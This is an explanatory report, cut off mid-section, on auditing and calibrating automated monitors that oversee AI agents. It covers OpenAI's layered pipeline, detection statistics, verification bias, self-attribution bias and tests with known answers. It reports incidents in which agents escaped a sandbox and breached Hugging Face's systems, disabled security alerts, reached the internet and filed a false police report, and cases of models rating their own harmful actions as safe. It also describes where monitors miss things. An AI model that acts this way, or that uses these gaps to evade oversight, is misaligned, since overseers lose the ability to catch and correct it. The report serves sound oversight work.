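# Human governance of automated AI monitors: auditing their performance, protecting their integrity and recalibrating them

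## What automated monitors do and how their performance is measured

An automated AI monitor is a system that reviews an AI agent's activity and scores or flags whatever looks harmful or unauthorised. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run code, edit files, search the web and send requests to other computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use AI models to monitor agents working inside their own companies, according to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology outlet that compared the three companies' disclosures. One reason is the volume of activity. A single Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, far more than human staff could read.

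People who rely on a monitor instead of reviewing an agent's actions themselves need to know how often it misses problems and how often it raises false alarms. To measure this, they first need to know what happens between the agent's action and a person's response.

### From an agent's action to a human response

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the agent opens a file of passwords it wasn't given permission to use. The software around the agent records this step in the transcript, which contains the session's messages, tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where available. The monitor receives the transcript, or the latest part of it, and returns a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the monitor flags the transcript. Transcripts that score lower get no further review unless someone has arranged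 it.

A flagged transcript may then go through a slower and more expensive automated review, which either drops the case or passes it on. A human reviewer reads the remaining cases and decides whether the agent did something wrong and whether to close the case, ask the engineer, change the passwords or stop the agent. OpenAI's March 2026 system was a shorter version of this process. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that read the tool use and reasoning of the company's coding agents after each session ended, and sent suspicious cases to people.

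A flag is a request for review. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions, and that the monitor can both miss problems and flag legitimate work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company also tracks flags over the course of training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. A monitor that misses many problems can therefore make the model look better than it is.

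Monitors differ in when they act. A blocking monitor holds an action, such as opening a password file, until it has scored it, and stops the action if the score is too high. An asynchronous monitor lets the agent carry on and reviews the transcript afterwards, anywhere from seconds to weeks later. Blocking can prevent harm, but every check slows the agent and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. As OpenAI notes, blocking an action also limits what researchers can learn about how the model would have behaved without the safeguard. Asynchronous review doesn't slow the agent and can take into account what the agent did next, but the action may be over by the time the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. Some systems combine the two by reviewing actions afterwards and pausing the agent when one is flagged, which blocks the next action but not the flagged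 one.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a much larger version of this pipeline. OpenAI had expanded its system after agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system has four layers, numbered from 0. The early layers use little computing power to check a large amount of traffic, and the later ones use more on the few cases that reach them.

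Layer 0 consists of activation probes. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that detects patterns in those numbers associated with bad behaviour. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (NDTV Profit) reports that OpenAI tuned its probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms, and also sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to the next layer. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes precedents at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen first and a language model reviews what they flag. Both systems look for misuse by human users rather than misbehaviour by the model.

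Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls for signs of deception, unauthorised action or attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and starts at Layer 1. So do runs that train the most advanced models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In both cases, Layer 1 reviews the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

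If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent (Layer 2) takes over. It reconstructs the sequence of events from the monitored agent's available transcripts and runs code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. It also looks up the purpose of the evaluation, because a cybersecurity test may have assigned the agent to break into a machine. OpenAI runs a security version, which looks for incidents that call for intervention, and an alignment version, which collects behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger.

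Layer 3 compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, system telemetry and records of past incidents. This helps because a transcript can be incomplete or misleading about what an agent did, and a network log separately records which computers it contacted. Layer 3 covers only sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. For other workloads, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

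Where paging is switched on, high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. Diario TI reports in *OpenAI* (2026) that false alarms keep OpenAI from running paging around the clock everywhere. Only training of the most advanced models can trigger a page at night. Most other traffic pages people during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic, so three automated reviews can find a Codex session to be a serious case without anyone being paged. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if no one dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

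The version that monitors customers' use of the models can pause the conversation and alert the customer, who then has to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. It does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's own reviewers.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Most measures of a monitor's performance come from four counts. In the invented example below, a monitor reviews 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are truly bad.

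| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad: 100 / 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags: 80 / 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 999 / 99,900, or 1%.
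- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad: 80 / 1,079, or about 7.4%.

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten of the monitor's flags are false, because harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by about a thousand to one. With recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If the base rate falls to 0.01% while *r* and *f* stay the same, the monitor catches 8 of the 10 bad cases in 100,000 transcripts but raises roughly 1,008 flags, so precision drops below 1%. The monitor still distinguishes bad transcripts from harmless ones as well as before, but its reviewers now read more than a hundred transcripts for each real case. Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because at the original base rate of 0.1% this monitor is right on 98.98% of transcripts, while one that never flagged anything would be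 right on 99.9%.

Losses compound in a layered system. If each of three layers flags 90% of the bad cases it receives and forwards only what it flags, the system catches about 73% of all bad cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Later layers can remove false alarms, but they cannot recover a case that an earlier layer dropped.

All of these figures depend on what counts as one case. Over a week, an agent may do something it should not without any single step looking alarming. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express, in *When AI agents slip the leash*, that current monitors are especially likely to miss slow, persistent attempts of this kind, and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it showed failures that earlier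 tests had not captured. The company then added monitoring of the whole trajectory, meaning the full course of a task, before restoring limited access.

The table also leaves out everything that never reached the monitor. Coverage is the share of relevant agent activity that reaches it. If agents produced 125,000 transcripts and the monitor received 100,000, coverage is 80%. If bad cases are spread evenly, the monitor catches 80 out of 125, so overall detection is coverage times recall, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The even spread is a generous assumption. Diario TI reports that Anthropic's automated review covered part of the traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that the company's incidents in cybersecurity evaluations happened in that part. If a sample of that size is random, any one bad transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed.

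Claims about monitoring coverage should state the total against which coverage is measured. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as its flagship GPT-6 Astra, but only most workloads of some less capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) claims monitoring across "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. "Most" could mean 55% or 99%. For outside developers, coverage depends on the type of request. OpenAI can monitor and stop some conversations, can only send alerts about others, and leaves a third group outside this system.

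Delay is the time between an action and the response to it. It helps to split this into the time until a monitor flags the action, the time until a person reviews it and the time until somebody acts. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. An Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company found out 72 days later, on 28 September, according to press coverage that Diario TI cites. Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its agents, published in June 2026, proposes to measure monitoring by coverage, detection and response time.

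### Calibration

Recall and precision describe a monitor's decisions at one threshold, while calibration is how closely its scores match how often, or how severely, things are actually wrong in the cases given those scores. If the scores are probabilities and the monitor is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 transcripts scored 0.8 are actually bad.

A monitor can be poorly calibrated and still rank transcripts very well. Suppose people check the transcripts scored 0.8 and find that 8% are bad. If the base rate is 0.1%, bad cases are eighty times more common in that group than in the traffic as a whole, so it makes sense to read that group first. But anyone who took 0.8 to mean an 80% probability would overestimate the risk tenfold, and might page staff at night or pause training as a result. The usual measure of ranking, the area under the curve (AUC), does not reflect this error. It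 is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged.

A monitor can lose its calibration without changing, if the share of transcripts that are bad changes. Suppose 1% of transcripts are bad, and a transcript that scores 0.5 has a 50% chance of being bad. The odds are 1 to 99 before scoring and 1 to 1 after, so a score of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 99. If the agents then move to safer work and only 0.1% of transcripts are bad, the odds before scoring drop to 1 to 999. The same score now raises them to 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%, even though the monitor ranks transcripts as well as before.

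Some monitors instead rate severity, for instance from 1 to 10. Such a monitor performs well if its scores roughly match informed people's judgements of severity, and if an 8 for a coding agent is as serious as an 8 for a model under evaluation. An organisation that applies one alert rule to both kinds of traffic assumes that their scores are comparable.

### Performance and integrity

A monitor's performance is how well it judges the transcripts it receives. Integrity is separate, and means that the monitor is running, receives the complete record, still has the model, instructions and settings that people approved, and delivers its alerts to the right place.

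The Hugging Face incident shows how much a monitor's performance in tests can differ from the protection it provides in practice. When OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. This is limited evidence of performance, because OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it already knew about, and has published no independent validation. In July, however, the misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluations where the incident began, so higher recall would have made no difference.

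Integrity failures can also be partial. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that tested OpenAI's earlier system over three weeks in July and August, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the monitor's notifications. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the monitor's judgement was at fault.

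Coverage affects both a monitor's performance and its integrity. People can document and defend a decision to leave a workload unmonitored. Losing transcripts from a workload that everybody believes is monitored is an integrity failure, and it is harder to notice because the dashboard shows no alerts whether the monitor has stopped receiving data or the agents have behaved well. People cannot confirm coverage from the alerts they do receive either. OpenAI tells developers that delivered alerts are not a complete audit history, and that a "paused" status confirms only that the system registered a block, not that the agent stopped.

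### What people can set

Few properties of a monitor are fixed. The people who run one choose, among other things:

- which workloads it covers, and what share of the remaining traffic gets a sampled review;
- what it reads. In one incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it saw the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it did not, perhaps because the reasoning made the actions sound justified;
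- which model does the monitoring, and with what instructions. OpenAI's monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on its sister models Terra and Luna, though OpenAI concedes that it had tuned the instructions for Sol;
- how often it runs, and how much earlier context it receives;
- the threshold, and the rules that send a flagged case to further review or to a person;
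- the hours in which alerts page people, and which alerts pause the agent without waiting for anyone;
- what else a flag may affect. OpenAI leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when the sample triggers a misalignment monitor, because lower rewards for revealing reasoning could teach a model to hide its misconduct.

Changing any of these can shift recall, precision or delay, and whoever makes the change needs to measure the effect. The hardest part is knowing which transcripts are truly bad, because real traffic does not come labelled, as the 100 bad transcripts in the table of counts did. Labelling it requires a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, and many organisations have not written one. As Arora told The Indian Express, "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." Most of the events that Google DeepMind's prototype flagged reflected misunderstanding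 or excess zeal, not hostile intent, and whether they count as hits or false alarms depends on how bad behaviour is defined. OpenAI's October post gives no numerical detection rates.

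## Why a monitor cannot establish its own calibration

An organisation cannot calibrate a monitor by using the monitor's own verdicts as labels, even though independent labelling is expensive. Calibration compares a monitor's scores with what was actually wrong in the transcripts, so it needs two sources of information. If the monitor supplies both, the comparison is circular. Suppose a monitor flags as bad every transcript it scores at 0.5 or more, and the organisation treats those flags as the truth. The monitor will then have 100% recall and no false alarms, but so would a monitor that assigned scores at random.

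Running the monitor twice on the same transcript can reveal some errors. If it scores the transcript 0.9 on one run and 0.2 on the next, at least one of the scores is badly off. But two scores of 0.2 don't show that 0.2 is correct, because the monitor may have the same blind spot on both runs.

A more sophisticated hope is that with enough verdicts, statisticians could separate a model's biases from real differences in what it judges. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined this for models that compare pairs of answers and tend to prefer elaborate ones. In the standard statistical model, the probability that the judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends on

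(θ*ₐ* − θ*ᵦ*) + *c*(*xₐ* − *xᵦ*),

where θ is an answer's true quality, *x* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and *c* is the extra weight the judge gives to elaboration. Now add any amount δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from *c*. The two changes cancel, and every predicted verdict stays the same. Verdicts that fit "elaborate answers are better" therefore fit "the judge overrates elaborate answers" equally well. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the researchers found that the data fitted every value of *c* equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

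Two kinds of outside information did help. One was a small set of trusted labels, which showed whether a proposed correction improved the judge's rankings. The other was pairs of texts with the same content, one terse and one elaborate, which varied presentation while holding quality fixed. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini such pairs, it chose the elaborate version every time. The same ambiguity arises when monitors score agents. If transcripts with fluent explanations get lower severity scores, we can't tell from the scores alone whether those agents behave better or the monitor is too lenient with them.

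### What people learn from flagged cases alone

Most organisations have some independent labels, because people review what the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 400 of those are bad. How well the monitor performs also depends on how many of the other 999,000 transcripts are bad, and no person has read those.

| | If 1 in 10,000 unflagged transcripts is bad | If 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts is bad |
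|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed bad | 400 | 400 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Bad but not flagged | about 100 | 999 |
| Recall | about 80% | about 29% |

The monitor's flags, scores and confirmed cases are identical in both columns. Recall equals *k* / (*k* + *mu*), where *k* is the number of confirmed cases, *u* the number of unflagged transcripts and *m* the share of those that are bad. Reviewing flags gives *k* but no information about *m*. It also gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate, because 600 false flags among roughly 999,000 harmless transcripts is about 0.06% in either column. A team can therefore estimate precision and the false alarm rate well without knowing whether its monitor catches most of the bad cases or fewer than a third.

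Estimating *m* from the scores of the unflagged transcripts assumes that the monitor is well calibrated at the low end of the scale, where nobody has checked it. If it is, the scores add up to the expected number of misses, so an average score of 0.0001 would mean about 100. If the scores are ten times too low, the average is still 0.0001, but the monitor has missed 999 cases.

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positives makes both a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and its false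 alarm rate look too high. In the extreme case of the million transcripts, an analyst who left out everything unreviewed would calculate a recall of 100%, because the monitor had flagged all 400 bad transcripts in the remaining data. The false alarm rate would also be 100%, because the monitor had flagged all 600 harmless ones too.

At the end of the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, men in the untreated group had biopsies even if their PSA was low, which revealed cancers that the PSA test had missed. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, about 15% of men with a PSA below 4.0 and a normal physical examination may have had the disease, and no PSA level was low enough to rule it out. People can check a monitor in the same way by labeling a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Statistical corrections for verification bias can't replace this labeling, because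 they need some verified negatives to work from. In the simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, they were also unreliable when there were few false negatives, as is likely for a monitor looking for rare misconduct.

### Models judging their own actions

Instead of paying people to label an agent's actions, a developer can ask the agent's own model whether what it just did was safe. If the question comes at the end of the session, the model can reuse the computation it has already done on the transcript. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether asking in the same session changes the answer. They had 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code patches and computer actions, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. In the baseline, the action appeared in a fresh conversation as a user's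 submission. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own work, and the model rated it either in the same response that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question in the next turn.

The models rated actions more favourably when the actions appeared as their own, and the increase was larger for bad actions than for good ones. This uneven increase lowered the AUC, which a uniform increase would not have changed. For code patches, the researchers ran the software's tests to find out which ones worked. In the baseline, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model gave its rating in reply to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response that produced it.

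Some of the effects on safety judgements were much larger. In one test, the researchers planted instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches. Self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch in one setting. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 for risk in the baseline but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier study of the same bias, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after doing it themselves.

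Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point whether the instructions credited the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. The bias depended on the patch's place in the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced the patch, which makes the bias easy to miss in testing. When Khullar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate patches from another model, its AUC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. A team that tested its monitor only on a fixed set of examples would base its threshold on that figure, and could then get the weaker performance in use.

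Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias, but moving the transcript into a fresh conversation largely avoided it. According to the discussion under *self attribution bias when ai monitors go easy on themselves*, a post about the study, models showed little leniency towards their own work in the baseline format. The finding is therefore a reason not to ask an agent to assess itself within its own session, but a much weaker reason not to use the same model as a separate monitor. The researchers used simple prompts and short tasks, and they say it is unclear how large the effect would be in long, realistic sessions where a model misbehaves of its own accord.

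Some earlier findings that models favour their own answers are also open to doubt. A model asked to judge a question it got wrong may vote for its own answer just because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by measuring how readily a judge chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant, and ordinary uncertainty on hard questions accounted for about 90% of the measured preference on average. This criticism doesn't apply to the self-attribution experiments, which kept the action the same and changed how it appeared. The cause matters less for calibration than it might seem, because the record contains the same low score whether a monitor passed a bad action because the action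 was its own or because the problem was too hard for it.

### Apollo's comparison of 16 models

Separate monitors have biases too, and Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives an idea of how large they are. Apollo, which develops monitors for AI agents, had 16 models score the same 2,904 transcripts of coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10. An editing model had inserted failures into real sessions: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems. A filter then removed transcripts that looked implausible. Each scoring model received the whole transcript, a scoring guide and the type of failure to look for, but was not told what the editing model had inserted, where it was or how severe it was meant to be.

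Some models consistently gave higher scores than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high and the Claude models low. The judges' scores could be far apart, as they were on two of the transcripts.

| | Agent runs a full production pipeline when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | Agent commits a website token that is public by design |
|---|---|---|
| Reference severity | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
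| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both transcripts and Opus 4.8 would flag neither. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation in the first transcript but gave it a 2 because the bug fix was correct and the system was internal. The researchers picked these two examples to illustrate the differences, and the better models did much better over the full set. Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation with the reference labels of any single model, at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

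Running one model several times and averaging its scores reduced random variation but left its bias in place. Averaging different models worked better, and the best combination of every size included models from more than one company. The researchers explain this with residuals, the differences between the reference score and a model's score. Residuals were correlated at up to 0.78 for pairs of Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. If two monitors' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. The variance halves when the errors are uncorrelated but falls by only 11% when the correlation is 0.78, so a second Claude monitor may add little to the first.

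Mixing model families improved ranking only modestly. Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 raised the correlation with the reference labels from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These gains are upper bounds, because the researchers used the same transcripts to choose the best combinations and to measure their performance.

The study's reference labels also came from models. Several models scored, reviewed and corrected each label in a pipeline, so a judge does well by agreeing with the pipeline, whether or not the pipeline is right. Apollo Research calls this circularity its most important caveat. The labels are better than a monitor's verdict on itself, because the pipeline had access to the details of the inserted failure and the judges did not. People also reviewed 100 cases by hand, and the pipeline matched their view in 99. But the researchers had kept adjusting the pipeline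 until it reached that level of agreement, so the figure is partly a product of the adjustment. Even on a fresh random sample, one mismatch in 100 would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of around 5%.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model's correlation with the reference. Validating one against the other would give an encouraging result but reveal little about their shared biases. The study is more useful for choosing between monitors than for estimating how many real incidents one of them would miss, because the researchers chose the mix of failures and only 45 transcripts had the maximum severity of 10.

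### Agreement among several monitors

A monitor can't vouch for itself, and how much a panel's agreement adds depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for model judges that chose the better of two answers, on examples with trusted labels. Their ten main judges had an average error correlation ρ of 0.21. The equivalent number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) for a panel of *n*, or about 3.5 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that, on a different task, nine judges from seven model families provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

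More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues' findings complicate Apollo's advice to combine models from different companies. Leading models from different companies shared their errors about as much as three Gemini models did among themselves (average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). Both results may hold, because choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring the severity of an agent's conduct. In their data, independence came from mixing strong models with weaker, openly available ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those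 of the strong models. Adding five such models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But this more independent panel was less accurate by majority vote than the three-company panel, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

None of these figures could have come from the judges' votes alone, because finding out whether two judges make the same mistakes requires knowing which of their verdicts are wrong. Two monitors that agree on 99% of transcripts may both be excellent or may share a large blind spot. The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to distinguish the two cases.

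### How much a model's stated confidence is worth

The best argument for self-assessment is that it takes little effort and covers every transcript. People can label a few hundred or a few thousand transcripts, while a monitor can attach a confidence estimate to each of a million, including those no person will read. If the monitor reported low confidence on the transcripts it was most likely to get wrong, reviewers would know where to look.

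*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found stated confidence useful for ranking agents' attempts from more to less likely to succeed. But it overestimated the probability of success under all three methods in the study, perhaps because a model that has committed to an action tends to justify it.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well three models could predict whether an agent built on the same model would complete a programming task. They used 100 tasks and ran each task's tests to find the true result. After seeing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave it an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% of it was. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The estimates also did little to separate correct work from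 incorrect work, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Predicting whether coding work will succeed isn't the same as predicting whether a misconduct verdict is right, but a monitor asked to vouch for its own verdicts is in a similar position.

Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate made them less overconfident. For Gemini and Claude it may also have improved the ranking, though with 100 tasks the differences weren't statistically significant. For GPT it only lowered all its estimates by about the same amount.

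A statistical adjustment worked far better for GPT's calibration. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies, reduced the average gap between GPT's stated probabilities and the observed success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. The curve was fitted to test results, so the information that corrected the calibration came from outside the model. But with an AUC of 0.58, the adjusted estimates can do little more than stay close to the overall success rate of 35%. They are accurate on average but of little use for identifying which piece of work is faulty.

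Agreement between the models did not mean their predictions were right, either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to predict success or failure before any work had started, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Self-assessment is therefore reasonable for deciding which transcripts people should read first, as long as the estimate of missed cases doesn't depend on it. A monitor's verdicts are also more useful when combined with some independent labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a method that estimates a judge's true and false positive rates from a small labelled set and uses them to correct for its errors on a much larger unlabelled one. The basic correction follows from the definitions of recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*. If the monitor flags a share *q* of all transcripts, the base rate is (*q* − *f*) / (*r*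 − *f*). When bad cases are rare, small errors in the rates estimated from the labelled set cause large errors in the result. For example, if a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 1.079% of transcripts, the base rate is 0.1%. But if the labelled set had put the false alarm rate at 1.05%, the same calculation would give about 0.04%.

### Who checks the checker?

The labels need checking too. If a second model checks the monitor, something has to check the second model, and so on. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls such regresses "infinite monitoring chains" and says they are inevitable when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to trust the experts.

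He shows that logic alone can still reveal some errors. If two monitors give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree on 2% of transcripts, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 1% or more. In a demonstration, he compared how GPT-4 and a panel of human graders had judged 25 pairs of answers. He proved from the counts of their verdicts, without knowing the right answers, that they could not both be more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict. This kind of check never raises a false alarm, but it can't identify which grader is at fault, and agreement never proves that either is right. It is also weak at detecting failures to catch rare misconduct, because two monitors that miss it in the same 999 transcripts out of a million will never disagree about them.

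The chain ends when a label comes from something other than a model's opinion. A network log can show whether an agent contacted an outside server, an access log can show whether it opened a password file, and running the tests shows whether its code works. A person applying a written rule has to decide whether the user had authorised the action, or whether deleting the files was reasonable.

The person checking a monitor can also be wrong, but people can estimate the monitor's miss rate without a perfect checker. They need labels whose mistakes are largely unrelated to the monitor's, and some idea of how common those mistakes are, which they can get by having two people label the same transcripts separately. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that checking can also get easier further along the chain of checks. For example, deciding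 whether a particular log entry supports the monitor's verdict is often simple, even when reconstructing a six-hour session is hard.

Human labels still contain considerable error. In the data that Corrada-Emmanuel used, human graders agreed about 80% of the time. He suggests treating an answer key as one more test-taker that might be mistaken. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of medical research, also warns that an imperfect reference standard generally biases the results.

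When bad transcripts are rare, reviewers' mistakes can severely bias the estimate of recall. In the example of a million transcripts, if 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged ones is bad, true recall is 80%. If reviewers wrongly call just 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts bad, they will appear to find about 1,100 misses where there are 100, and will estimate recall at 27%. A second review of every apparent miss, using logs where they exist, can remove most of this error and takes little work because there are few apparent misses. It is harder to correct for bad transcripts that reviewers overlook, because finding them would mean rereading the transcripts already passed as harmless. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts is bad and reviewers overlook half of them, they will estimate recall at 44% when it is really 29%.

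Unequal checking biases the estimate in the same direction. A flagged transcript may get an automated investigation, a search of the logs and an hour of an engineer's time, while an unflagged one in an audit gets a quick read. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem in medicine, where patients with positive results get a better reference test than those with negative ones, which makes the test being evaluated look more accurate than it is. Using the same procedure for both groups removes this bias, but labeling each unflagged transcript then takes more work.

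Even careful labelling misses some errors, because the reviewers rely on the same evidence as the monitor. If the transcript omits the harmful step and no other system recorded it, the reviewers will label the session harmless, as the monitor did, and the monitor's error will be counted as a correct result.

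## Testing a monitor on cases with known answers

Labelling is easier when the tester knows the answer before the monitor scores the case. A tester who plants a leaked password in a transcript knows the transcript is bad, and only has to check whether the monitor flags it. The share of these transcripts that the monitor flags is its recall on them, and the share of known harmless transcripts that it flags is its false alarm rate on those. These tests can't measure the base rate of bad cases in real traffic, because the tester decides how many to include. They also can't show whether the bad cases in real traffic resemble the ones in the test.

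Known cases come from four main sources:

| Source | Where the label comes from | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | The benchmark's makers labelled the cases | Whether the monitor works on this organisation's agents, tasks and rules |
| Synthetic transcript | The tester planted the harmful action | Whether real misconduct looks like the planted kind |
| Replay of a real incident | Investigators worked out what happened | Whether the monitor would catch a different incident |
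| Employee report | Somebody noticed the problem | Whether the monitor catches what people overlook |

Even a perfect result is weak evidence if there are few cases. If a monitor flags all *n* of *n* bad cases, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. With 30 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and a tester needs about 300 cases to bring that limit down to 1%. These figures assume that the cases are a random sample of the misconduct the tester cares about, which is rarely true of any of the four sources.

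### Public benchmarks

A monitor can do well in a test by reacting to the subject of a task instead of to what the agent did. If all the bad transcripts involve hacking and all the harmless ones involve spreadsheets, a monitor that flags every mention of hacking gets a perfect score. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task, for a total of 3,010 samples. A monitor that reacts only to the subject will flag both halves of a pair, so its false alarm rate will be as high as its recall.

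The labels come from different places for different kinds of misbehaviour:

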